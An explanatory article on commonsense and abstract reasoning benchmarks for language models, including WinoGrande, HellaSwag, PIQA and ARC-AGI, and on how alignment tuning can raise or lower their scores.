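# Commonsense and abstract reasoning benchmarks for language models, and whether alignment tuning changes their scores

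## What are commonsense and abstract reasoning, and what is alignment tuning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well these models reason. Commonsense benchmarks describe everyday situations, while abstract reasoning benchmarks consist of puzzles that require finding or following a rule. Most models in public use have also gone through alignment tuning, which is further training meant to make their answers more helpful and less harmful. This training can raise or lower their benchmark scores.

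*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, in which OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on human judgements of its answers. Hired raters preferred the tuned version of the largest model to the original about 85% of the time. During the reinforcement learning, however, scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, including HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The training may have damaged the model's understanding of everyday events, or it may only have changed how the model spreads probability over possible answers. Telling these apart requires looking closely at what the tests measure and what the tuning involved.

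### Two kinds of reasoning

Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from everyday knowledge about objects, events and people that speakers leave unstated. For example, most people judge that a dropped glass is more likely to break on tile than on carpet. They already know that glass is brittle and carpet is soft, so nobody has to mention it.

In practice, it is hard to separate everyday knowledge from other knowledge. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing definitions, merged them into one and applied it to two question sets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. A large portion of the questions did not concern commonsense knowledge, and language models scored lower on those that did. An overall score on these sets therefore overstates a model's common sense.

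Abstract reasoning is finding or applying a rule that does not depend on familiar content. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, give an example in which a brown cube turns on a light, a yellow sphere does not, and a brown cube together with a blue cylinder does. The task is to say what the blue cylinder would do alone. The correct answer is "unknown", because the cube is enough to explain the third observation, and experience with real cubes or cylinders does not help in working this out. Other tasks state the rule and test only whether the model can apply it. *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) lists several, such as joining the last letters of a series of words, which is simple for people but has been hard for language models.

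Researchers do not agree on what would show that a model is an abstract reasoner, and experiments by Yun and colleagues illustrate why. They took a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights) that did little better than guessing on several puzzle sets. They then retrained only the embedding layer, which turns incoming text into vectors, and froze everything else. On some of the sets, the model now did about as well as one adjusted throughout the network, but the improvement did not necessarily carry over to other puzzles. Training the layer first on puzzles with shuffled answers also prepared it for new variants nearly as well as training on correct answers, so most of the benefit of this earlier training came from familiarity with the puzzles' vocabulary. These results are compatible with the view that the model could already make the inferences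 and lacked only input it could read, but one can also object that an abstract reasoner should not need a new input layer for each puzzle.

Commonsense and abstract reasoning are hard to separate because familiar content affects even formal tasks. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that mix reasoning with domain knowledge from those that minimise the role of knowledge, which it describes as aiming for varying degrees of abstraction. Syllogisms, the classical exercises in deduction, show the difficulty. The argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but it is easy to accept because its conclusion is true. The flaw is plain when letters replace the nouns. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "content effect", long familiar from human psychology, as a weakness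 of language models too.

People also show the reverse pattern, in which commonsense questions have an abstract structure. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and the geometry is the same if a painting replaces the city. Yet people were right on 64% of the items of this type with distant landmarks and 58% of those with nearby objects, and the models tended to have trouble with the same categories as people. When the researchers intervened on individual units inside the models, they found that the resemblance to human answers came more from units sensitive to the particular content than from units sensitive to the abstract structure. This is evidence about models, and only indirectly about people,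 but it counts against assuming that anyone who solves an abstract problem has used abstract reasoning.

### What a model computes, and how training changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(next token | all earlier tokens)

To write an answer, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. Every training stage adjusts the weights that produce these probabilities, so a stage meant to make answers more polite can also change how the model answers a question that tests commonsense or abstract reasoning.

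**Pretraining** is the first stage and produces a base model. The developer trains the network on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights to raise the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process unusually fully, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its models. The institute pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The second set deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may owe some of its score to material that resembles later tuning.

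**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) continues training the model with the same next-token objective, on a much smaller set of example prompts with written answers. It teaches the model to respond to a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

**Preference tuning** trains the model to produce answers that people or a judge model prefer. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rank several answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings by scoring each answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model,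 because the reward model only approximates what people want.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward model or the cycle of writing and grading. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The pairs don't have to record anyone's preferences. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs for Olmo 3 came from a simple heuristic in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

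**Safety tuning** trains a model to refuse harmful requests or to handle them safely. Developers do this with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. They can also start before tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic alignment data to the ordinary training mixture.

**Reasoning training** rewards a model for correct solutions to checkable problems or shows it examples of them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a fixed rule. The rule may compare a final number with the answer key or run a program against its tests. A reasoning model is one that has learned, usually through this kind of training, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

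Alignment tuning here means preference tuning and safety tuning. It excludes reasoning training, although usage varies: van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, discuss verifiable rewards under preference tuning and call the aim "objective alignment". That grouping is unhelpful for comparing reasoning scores, because a method that rewards correct mathematics should raise mathematics scores, and if it ran alongside preference tuning, its gains could hide a loss caused by preference tuning.

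The two are easily mixed, as in Olmo 3. Its Instruct version gives short, direct answers and looks like an ordinary aligned assistant. But *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that this version also went through supervised training on long reasoning, which improved its mathematics and code, before instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The difference between its score and the base model's reflects all of these stages. A cleaner comparison uses the versions saved immediately before and after one stage, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does with Olmo 3 to study variety in model answers. Even then, a gain from DPO in the Olmo 3 reasoning model would be weak evidence that training on human preferences improves reasoning in general, because Ettinger and colleagues chose the DPO data partly to extend the model's reasoning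 beyond what SFT had achieved.

### Accuracy, chance and the human baseline

Most reasoning benchmarks report accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. With *k* equally likely options, the chance level is 1/*k*. Yun and colleagues list chance levels of 50%, 33.3% and 12.5% for puzzles with two, three and eight options. Their unmodified Llama 2 scored close to chance on both a two-option set (52.0%) and an eight-option set (12.9%). Open questions, which require the model to produce its own answer, have no comparable chance level. The same model scored 1.0% on one such set, the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

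The formula (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance) puts tests with different numbers of options on a common scale. An accuracy of 70% is then 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on a two-option test, and 60% of the way on a four-option test. Chance also limits what a comparison before and after tuning can reveal. Ettinger and colleagues note that small models can score at chance on some tasks. Tuning can hardly lower the score of a model that is already guessing.

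The human baseline is the accuracy of people on the same questions, and it is often lower than one would expect. In Studdiford and Lupyan's two-option scenarios, people averaged 71%, compared with 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Carelessness does not seem to explain the human errors, since a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again. A model can therefore exceed the human baseline on a test of everyday life and still make odd errors. Baselines are also difficult to compare across tests, because the people tested differ in number, expertise and effort. *Watson & Holmes* lists the lack of consistent human baselines as a common defect of reasoning benchmarks.

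### The alignment tax

If alignment tuning lowers a capability score, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. The idea is older than the experiments on language models. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry refers to work from 2017 on the extra development time that an aligned system would need, and to a 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Used this broadly, the term covers anything given up to make a system aligned. In an Alignment Forum wiki entry, markovial and Dakara write that with no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and that with the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless.

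Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, examined how alignment affects benchmark scores under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Their intervention was mild and did not use RLHF. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each test question, or trained the model to behave as if the conversations were there. On programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the conversations, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, scores fell slightly at all model sizes, though changing the question format affected them much more. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the losses they saw during RLHF, including on HellaSwag.

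For benchmark scores the definition is a subtraction:

alignment tax = mean score before tuning − mean score after tuning

A positive value is a loss and a negative value is an alignment bonus. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference, with the pretrained model as the starting point. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the tax as a family of possible trade-offs that researchers should measure together with safety.

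*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) supplies a worked example. After tuning on a set of human preferences about helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had lost ground on all five capability benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 68.78 | 66.22 | 2.56 |
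| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 80.55 | 70.68 | 9.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 83.62 | 81.57 | 2.05 |
| HumanEval | programming | 66.46 | 62.80 | 3.66 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | 84.91 | 76.27 | 8.64 |
| Mean | | 76.86 | 71.51 | 5.35 |

The mean tax was 5.35 points, alongside a gain of 3.76 points on the measure of alignment. The largest loss was in instruction following, which is not a reasoning test, while scores on science questions fell by only about two points. The apparent effect on reasoning therefore depends on which benchmark is used. The "before" model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned, so the 5.35 points measure the loss from a further round of tuning. Sun and colleagues also ran their experiments on Instruct models, although they define the tax relative to the pretrained model.

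## What do the standard commonsense benchmarks ask?

Papers that report a commonsense score for a language model often use one of seven multiple-choice sets that appeared in 2018 and 2019. These sets were all difficult to design because a question that is trivial for a person may contain wording that gives the answer away to a program that doesn't understand the situation. The Winograd schema challenge, an older and much smaller test, shows what such clues look like and how hard they are to avoid.

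### Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in the early 2010s as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only one word or phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the well-known example "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know that an object has to be smaller than its container.

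A program that relies on word association, meaning how often words occur together in text, should do no better than chance. If it picks "trophy" because that noun occurs more often with the other words in the sentence, it will pick "trophy" again in the twin sentence, where nearly all of those words recur, and get one of the two questions wrong. Only the changed word could alter its choice, and a good schema uses a word that is associated about equally with both nouns. Some pairs fail this standard. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "predators" is so much more closely associated with "lions" that a program can answer without considering who ate whom.

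*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis that found associations of this kind in 13.5% of the 273 original questions. It also reports that a 2016 program answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and that by 2019 RoBERTa, an early pretrained language model, reached 90.1% after training on similar questions. People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another. Yet according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), none of the systems that came close to human performance had achieved commonsense reasoning.

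WinoGrande is a much larger set in the same format, with a blank in place of the pronoun and two nouns to choose from. In one item, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences in pairs. To avoid repetition, they had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Three other workers checked each question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed.

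The published set has 43,972 questions, and random guessing would get 50% of them right. On the test questions, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 50.0% when it was shown only the blank and the words right around and after it, so those words alone did not help it choose the right answer.

### HellaSwag and adversarial filtering

In HellaSwag, the model reads a short passage describing an activity and chooses the most plausible of four continuations. In one passage, a woman is chasing a dog outside, trying to give it a bath. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The passages come from video captions and WikiHow articles. There are 70,000 questions, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

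Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built HellaSwag because a similar benchmark, SWAG, had become too easy. BERT, another early pretrained model, scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. But it scored 74.8% when the researchers hid the passage and left only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. A language model had written SWAG's wrong endings, and BERT had evidently learned to recognise the style of machine-written text.

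Adversarial filtering is a way of removing such giveaways. For HellaSwag it worked like this:

1. The researchers took passages together with their real continuations.
2. GPT, the first of OpenAI's models of that name, wrote many alternative endings for each passage.
3. The researchers divided the questions at random into two parts and trained BERT on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
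4. BERT judged the endings in the other part. Where it easily spotted a generated ending, the procedure replaced that ending with another from the stock.
5. The researchers repeated steps 3 and 4, each time with a fresh copy of BERT and a new random division, until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.
6. Crowd workers rated the real ending and five generated ones for each passage. The researchers replaced generated endings that seemed realistic and kept the questions on which the workers agreed most.

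The procedure depends on a strong language model to generate the wrong endings. When SWAG's older model generated them, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, but when GPT generated them for the same kind of caption, accuracy fell below 30%. The human check is just as important. People initially got only 60% of the video-caption questions right, and the check raised this to 94%, though it also made the questions easier for BERT.

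On HellaSwag's final test set, people scored 95.6% and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3%. Another model scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag, so a filter tuned to BERT had produced questions that were hard for other models too. Some faulty questions remained, and researchers later released a cleaned version called GoldenSwag.

WinoGrande's filter, AfLite, deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. People wrote all of WinoGrande's sentences, so there is no machine style to detect. AfLite targets patterns that run across the whole set, which *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) notes are easy to miss when checking questions one at a time. For example, it flagged a pair of sentences about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can work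 out what "them" refers to by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loved, and the same trick works on many other questions.

To find such questions, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 examples, which they then threw away. They used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Next they trained 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. Every question *e* then received a score:

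score(*e*) = correct predictions for *e* / all predictions for *e*

In each round, AfLite removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they scored at least 0.75. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified, which left 12,282 questions. Since RoBERTa computes the embeddings only once, AfLite takes far less computation than retraining BERT in every round.

However, the filter can remove one sentence of a pair and keep the other, which then lacks the twin needed to detect guessing by association. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions lack a twin, whereas *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the sentences are not Winograd schemas.

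RoBERTa reached its 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 WinoGrande questions, including the 31,000 that AfLite had removed. When the researchers trained it on only the 9,248 questions that passed the filter, it performed at chance. Much of its success therefore depended on a large number of training questions, so the score is a poor guide to the common sense it had acquired in pretraining.

### Questions about objects and people

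PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) tests knowledge of how objects behave. Each question states a goal and offers two possible solutions. In one question, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the solutions are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or with a hair net. The hair net is correct because it lets air through but stops the lost object. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

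*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) tests physical commonsense because people seldom write such knowledge down; few texts, for example, warn against applying eyeshadow with a toothpick. At first, crowd workers kept thinking of obvious tools such as forks and knives, so the researchers showed them projects from Instructables, a do-it-yourself site. The workers then wrote a goal, a working solution and a subtly wrong alternative.

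PIQA has about 21,000 questions, and random guessing scores 50%. People scored 94.9% on the validation questions, while RoBERTa scored 77.1% on the test questions. BERT normally beat GPT, but here it scored 66.8% to GPT's 69.2%, probably because Bisk and colleagues had used BERT's embeddings in AfLite, the filter that removed the questions easiest for BERT. A model's score on a new benchmark can therefore depend on whether the builders used that model to filter the questions.

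The questions in Social IQa are about people's motives, feelings and likely actions. In one item, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) took its situations from ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short events with their typical causes and effects. Crowd workers turned the events into small stories and wrote the correct answers.

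Workers wrote some of the wrong answers to resemble the correct one in topic and style. The rest were correct answers to a different question about the same story. For example, "get ready to eat" is a sensible answer if the question is what Alex did before the spill, but not if it is what Alex will want to do afterward. These answers don't sound like deliberate mistakes because the people who wrote them were trying to be right.

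Social IQa has 37,588 questions with three options each, so the chance level is 33.3%. The larger BERT model scored 64.5%. Some clues remained in the options, since BERT reached 45.5% on the validation questions when given only the answer options. People scored only 84.4%, perhaps because social questions often have more than one reasonable answer. For example, one item asks what Sydney, who has just dressed for the day, will want to do next, and the options include both going to the pool and going to work. A model that scores above 84% may simply be good at predicting which answer most crowd workers would pick.

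### Questions that draw on facts

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) bases its questions on ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts by relations such as location and cause. For instance, ConceptNet links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each such group, a crowd worker wrote three questions, each with exactly one of the three places as its answer. One question asks where to stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet, and the answer is a bridge. The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own, so each question has five options and random guessing would score 20% on average.

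The original paper reports 12,247 questions, although *Beyond Language* (2020) gives 12,102. People scored 88.9% on a sample of 100 questions, and the larger BERT model scored 55.9% on the test set. Most of the difficulty comes from the closely related wrong options. When the researchers replaced them with random concepts, BERT scored 92.3%. They also examined 100 questions by hand and judged that 13% required factual knowledge, such as the number of hours in a day. That fits the later finding by Do and colleagues that a large portion of the set doesn't concern common sense.

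OpenBookQA combines school science with everyday knowledge. One question asks which of four things would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. Answering it requires the scientific fact that metal conducts heat and the everyday knowledge that steel is a metal. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, gave each crowd worker one of 1,326 science facts and asked for a question that combined it with a second, commonly known fact. They kept a question only if two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word association, got it wrong and at least four of five other workers then got it right.

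OpenBookQA has 5,957 questions with four options each. Humans score 91.7%, and the best model without extra help scored 50.2%. A model that saw only the options, without the question, scored almost as high, at 49.6%. Mihaylov and colleagues suggest that people tend to write the correct answer first and then add wrong ones that resemble each other, so the correct answer stands out. A model given both facts that the question writer had in mind scored 76.9%, so finding the relevant knowledge was a large part of the problem, but combining the facts was also difficult.

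AI2 ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains 7,787 science questions from school tests. It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In a typical item, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them together, and the test-taker must choose the skin surface that will produce the most heat, which is dry palms. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) ran a text-search program and a word-association program on all the questions. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set, often written ARC-Challenge, and the rest form the Easy Set.

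Most questions have four options, so chance is about 25%. None of the models Clark and colleagues tested did significantly better than chance on the Challenge Set. Six months later, Mihaylov and colleagues reported a best score of 33.87%. Talmor and colleagues point out that science questions often require common sense but also need specialised knowledge. AI2 ARC is therefore a less direct test of common sense than, say, PIQA.

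### Comparing the seven benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Options | Chance | Human | Best machine at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | choose the noun that fills a blank | 43,972 | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| HellaSwag | choose how a passage continues | 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% |
| PIQA | choose how to achieve a physical goal | about 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% |
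| Social IQa | explain or predict behaviour and feelings | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 64.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | choose a concept that fits a description | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% |
| OpenBookQA | apply a science fact to a new case | 5,957 | 4 | 25% | 91.7% | 50.2% |
| AI2 ARC (Challenge Set) | answer a school science question | 2,590 | usually 4 | about 25% | – | near chance |

Guessing accounts for much of the difference between PIQA's higher score and HellaSwag's lower one in the last column. RoBERTa was 54% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on PIQA, and BERT was 30% of the way on HellaSwag. The gap between people and machines also exaggerates how little the machines knew, because the builders usually removed questions that programs of the time could answer.

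The human scores are not quite what they seem, either. For WinoGrande, the researchers asked three people each question and counted the majority answer. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.85 this gives 0.94, so people who individually score 85% could produce WinoGrande's human baseline of 94.0%. An ambiguous sentence misleads several people at once, so real mistakes are not independent, and the typical individual probably scores between 85% and 94%. The human scores for HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA also come from majority votes. OpenBookQA's human score estimates how well a single person does, so the lower figure doesn't mean its questions are harder for people.

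### Later scores and present uses

Later models closed much of the gap on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces a paraphrased version of the benchmark, lists scores that developers published for the original in 2023 and 2024. Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, scored 66.6%. Llama 2 scored between 69.2% and 80.2% depending on its size, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters scored 83.7%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5%. The smallest Llama 2 model scored lower than RoBERTa did in 2019, but RoBERTa had been trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions. Developers now usually test models without this training and include at most a few solved examples in the prompt.

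Scores on AI2 ARC have risen even more. In September 2018, Mihaylov and colleagues gave 33.87% as the best score so far on the Challenge Set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in the tuning experiment described earlier started at 83.62%.

These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they don't rank today's strongest systems, but they show how little room for improvement was left. The WinoGrande test answers are not public, so researchers report results on the 1,267 validation questions. GPT-4 trails the human baseline by about 82 of these questions, and some of those may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. On the Challenge Set, the small Llama model missed only 192 of 1,172 test questions. Neither benchmark can therefore separate considerably stronger models well. The same will be true of the other five benchmarks wherever strong models approach the human score, which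 is lowest on Social IQa.

Small models still have plenty of room to improve on WinoGrande. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored close to chance on the abstract puzzles of Yun and colleagues, scores about 19 points above chance on WinoGrande. The largest Llama 2 scores another 11 points higher, so scores improve across the whole range of sizes. Developers comparing training methods on small models need a test like this, where scores are neither stuck at chance nor close to the maximum.

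The multiple-choice format also suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to pick an option. *Beyond Language* describes how an evaluator can score WinoGrande by putting each noun in the blank and checking which of the two sentences the model gives a higher probability. Evaluators can compare HellaSwag's endings the same way, usually correcting for their different lengths.

The same tests work for chat models and reasoning models, which can write out an answer. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses the Challenge Set with direct answers, with written reasoning, and with written reasoning in an Italian translation. This flexibility makes the benchmarks convenient for testing a model before and after alignment tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used HellaSwag this way, and the Llama 3.1 experiment used AI2 ARC. Tuning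 on helpfulness ratings doesn't directly teach a model school science or how everyday events unfold, so a lower score afterward suggests a side effect of the tuning.

The size of the test set limits how small a side effect researchers can detect. The Llama 3.1 model's loss on the Challenge Set was 24 answers out of 1,172. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions, the same percentage loss would be about ten answers.

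## What do the standard abstract reasoning benchmarks ask?

Unlike commonsense benchmarks, abstract reasoning benchmarks are meant to pose problems that everyday knowledge doesn't help solve. The best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its first two versions use puzzles with coloured grids, and the third uses small video games without instructions. BIG-Bench Hard and its successor use written tasks. Many studies of alignment tuning also report mathematics and science tests as "reasoning", although these tests require a good deal of knowledge.

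### How an ARC-AGI-1 task works

An ARC-AGI-1 task begins with a few pairs of grids, often three. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares this to few-shot learning, with the pairs as the only training examples. Grids range from a single cell to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

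An invented example uses 3 × 3 grids with a black background. In the first pair, the input has one blue cell in the top left corner, and the output has a blue left column. In the second pair, the input has a red cell in the middle of the right column, and the output has a red right column. The likeliest rule is that a coloured cell fills its column. The first pair would also fit a rule that colour only spreads downwards, but the second pair excludes it because the cell above the red one also turns red. The test grid has a green cell at the top of the middle column and a yellow cell at the bottom of the left column, so the answer has a yellow left column, a green middle column and a black right column. Neither example had two coloured cells, so the solver also has to assume that the rule applies to each one separately.

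An answer counts only if the size of the grid and the colour of every cell are right. Solvers have two attempts under the rules of the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the benchmark. Even a guesser who knew that the answer was a 3 × 3 grid would have a billion (10⁹) possible colourings to choose from, so blind guessing scores practically zero, unlike on the multiple-choice tests.

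The foundation also reports what each system cost to run, because a program can raise its score by trying a huge number of solutions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the score against the cost per task. Entrants in its competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, had a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The leaderboard labels models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 "Base LLMs" when they answer without extended reasoning. Their developers had already tuned these models, so they aren't base models in the sense used here, and comparing them with the reasoning systems on the same chart doesn't show the effect of alignment tuning.

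### Why Chollet tests unfamiliar rules

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates intelligence from skill. A program can learn to play chess very well with enough practice games, but its strength then depends on how much practice it had. The paper instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not met before. So a system that needs three examples to learn a rule is more intelligent than one that needs three million, even if both end up applying it equally well.

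A fair comparison between people and machines has to control for what each already knows. Chollet therefore built the tasks on "core knowledge", basic ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry that people acquire very early, and left out language. He designed 1,000 tasks by hand and kept some hidden so that developers could not train on them.

Even when the test tasks are hidden, a developer can write thousands of similar grid puzzles and train a model on them. The model's score would still show that it can apply what it learned to new puzzles, but not how little experience it needed, which is what Chollet set out to measure. Other researchers have built simpler variants, such as ConceptARC and letter-string analogies, to check whether models grasp the intended rules.

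### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

Most approaches did poorly on the first version of ARC for about five years. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 90% of systems solved tasks that required one simple change to the whole grid. Success rates were 40–60% on tasks that involved moving or turning particular objects, and below 10% on tasks that required abstraction over several steps. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.5%.

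The survey also lists weaknesses that successful systems exploited. Most tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, some kinds of transformation were more common than others, and a program with enough computing power could find many answers by brute force. Such a program combines basic operations, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour, until a combination reproduces all the example pairs. If it has 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step sequences, which a computer can check quickly, but 10 billion five-step sequences. Requiring more steps therefore makes this kind of search much less practical, at least when the program cannot tell which sequences are promising.

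Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the new version kept the coloured grids, the example pairs and the restriction to core knowledge. It has fewer tasks that a program can solve by near-trivial means and a wider range of difficulty, so that scores separate strong systems from weak ones. The researchers also tested people on the tasks to get a human baseline for accuracy and difficulty. The column puzzle would be closer to an ARC-AGI-2 task if a coloured cell filled its column when the grid contained an even number of coloured cells, and its row when the number was odd. A person could still find this rule from a few examples, but a solver that noticed only the columns would fail.

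Scores started very low. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 3.0% in May 2025, and the winning entry in that year's competition reached 24.03%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5%. OpenAI's own results table lists 95.0% for its later model GPT-6 Astra. On the original ARC-AGI-1, Opus 5 scored 97.5%.

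Competition entries must run without internet access, and their results show that a high score no longer requires a large commercial model. In December 2026 the Fields Model team won with 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is about twelve times o3's score from the year before, although the two may not have faced the same tasks. A system prepared for these puzzles can do well on them while being unable to do much else, so the small model's higher score does not show that it reasons better than o3 in general. For the same reason, an ARC-AGI-2 score is more informative about a general-purpose model than about an entry built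 for the competition.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The first two versions give the solver all the information at once, but in ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, the solver has to find it. Each task is a turn-based game on a 64 × 64 grid, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games with a total of 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for the competition. People with no prior knowledge of the games have solved all 135.

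In one public game, the player has to reproduce a small target picture using a container of paint. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 failed at it. By its fourth step, the model had inferred that one action rotates the container, and by its sixth, that another pours the paint. It did not work out from these that it had to line up the container before pouring. In a different game, GPT-5.5 inferred that it might be playing the arcade game Breakout and pursued the wrong goal. Both models could describe the effects of single actions, but neither worked out how the whole game worked.

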